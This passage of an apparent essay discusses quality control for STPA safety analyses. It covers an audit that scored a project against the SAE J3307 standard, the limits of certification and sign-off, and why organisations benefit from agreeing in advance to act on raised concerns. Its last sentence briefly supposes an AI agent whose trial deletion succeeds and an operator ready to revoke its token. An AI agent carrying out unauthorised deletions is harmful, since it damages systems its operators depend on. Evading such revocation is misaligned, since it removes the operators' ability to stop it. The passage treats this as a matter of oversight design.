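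This has already happened to STPA, at least in part. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. They scored it against SAE J3307, an engineering standard published in March 2025 that defines what a complete STPA must include. Of the 70 items, the team had not addressed 57 at all, had partly addressed ten and had mostly addressed one. It had fully addressed none, and two did not apply. The team was talented and used STPA's terms, but had done little of the required work. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviewing quality.

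The standard did not exist until March 2025, so a low score is not evidence of negligence. The auditors have a stake in the conclusion, since Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created a version of it for security. They note that without the audit, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". That conclusion may be unfair to STPA, but if advocates can blame every disappointing result on poor execution, no result will count against the method. An analysis that met the standard and still missed a serious hazard would be more informative.

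Thomas and Young recommend certified practitioners and a formal sign-off for important projects. These steps would catch an analysis that is STPA in name only, but not one that was complete when the engineer signed it and went out of date when the developer released a new AI model. A signature could also make people less inclined to check the analysis.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that appointing an official critic solves this, because people tend to discount criticism they see as part of the procedure. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. The most important factor, Kroll and colleagues argue, is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again under pressure. Google's analysts identified some flaws weeks before the outages, which happened anyway. An operator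 that has already agreed to revoke a token if a trial deletion succeeds can do so the same day, without first discussing whether the agent is too useful to interrupt.
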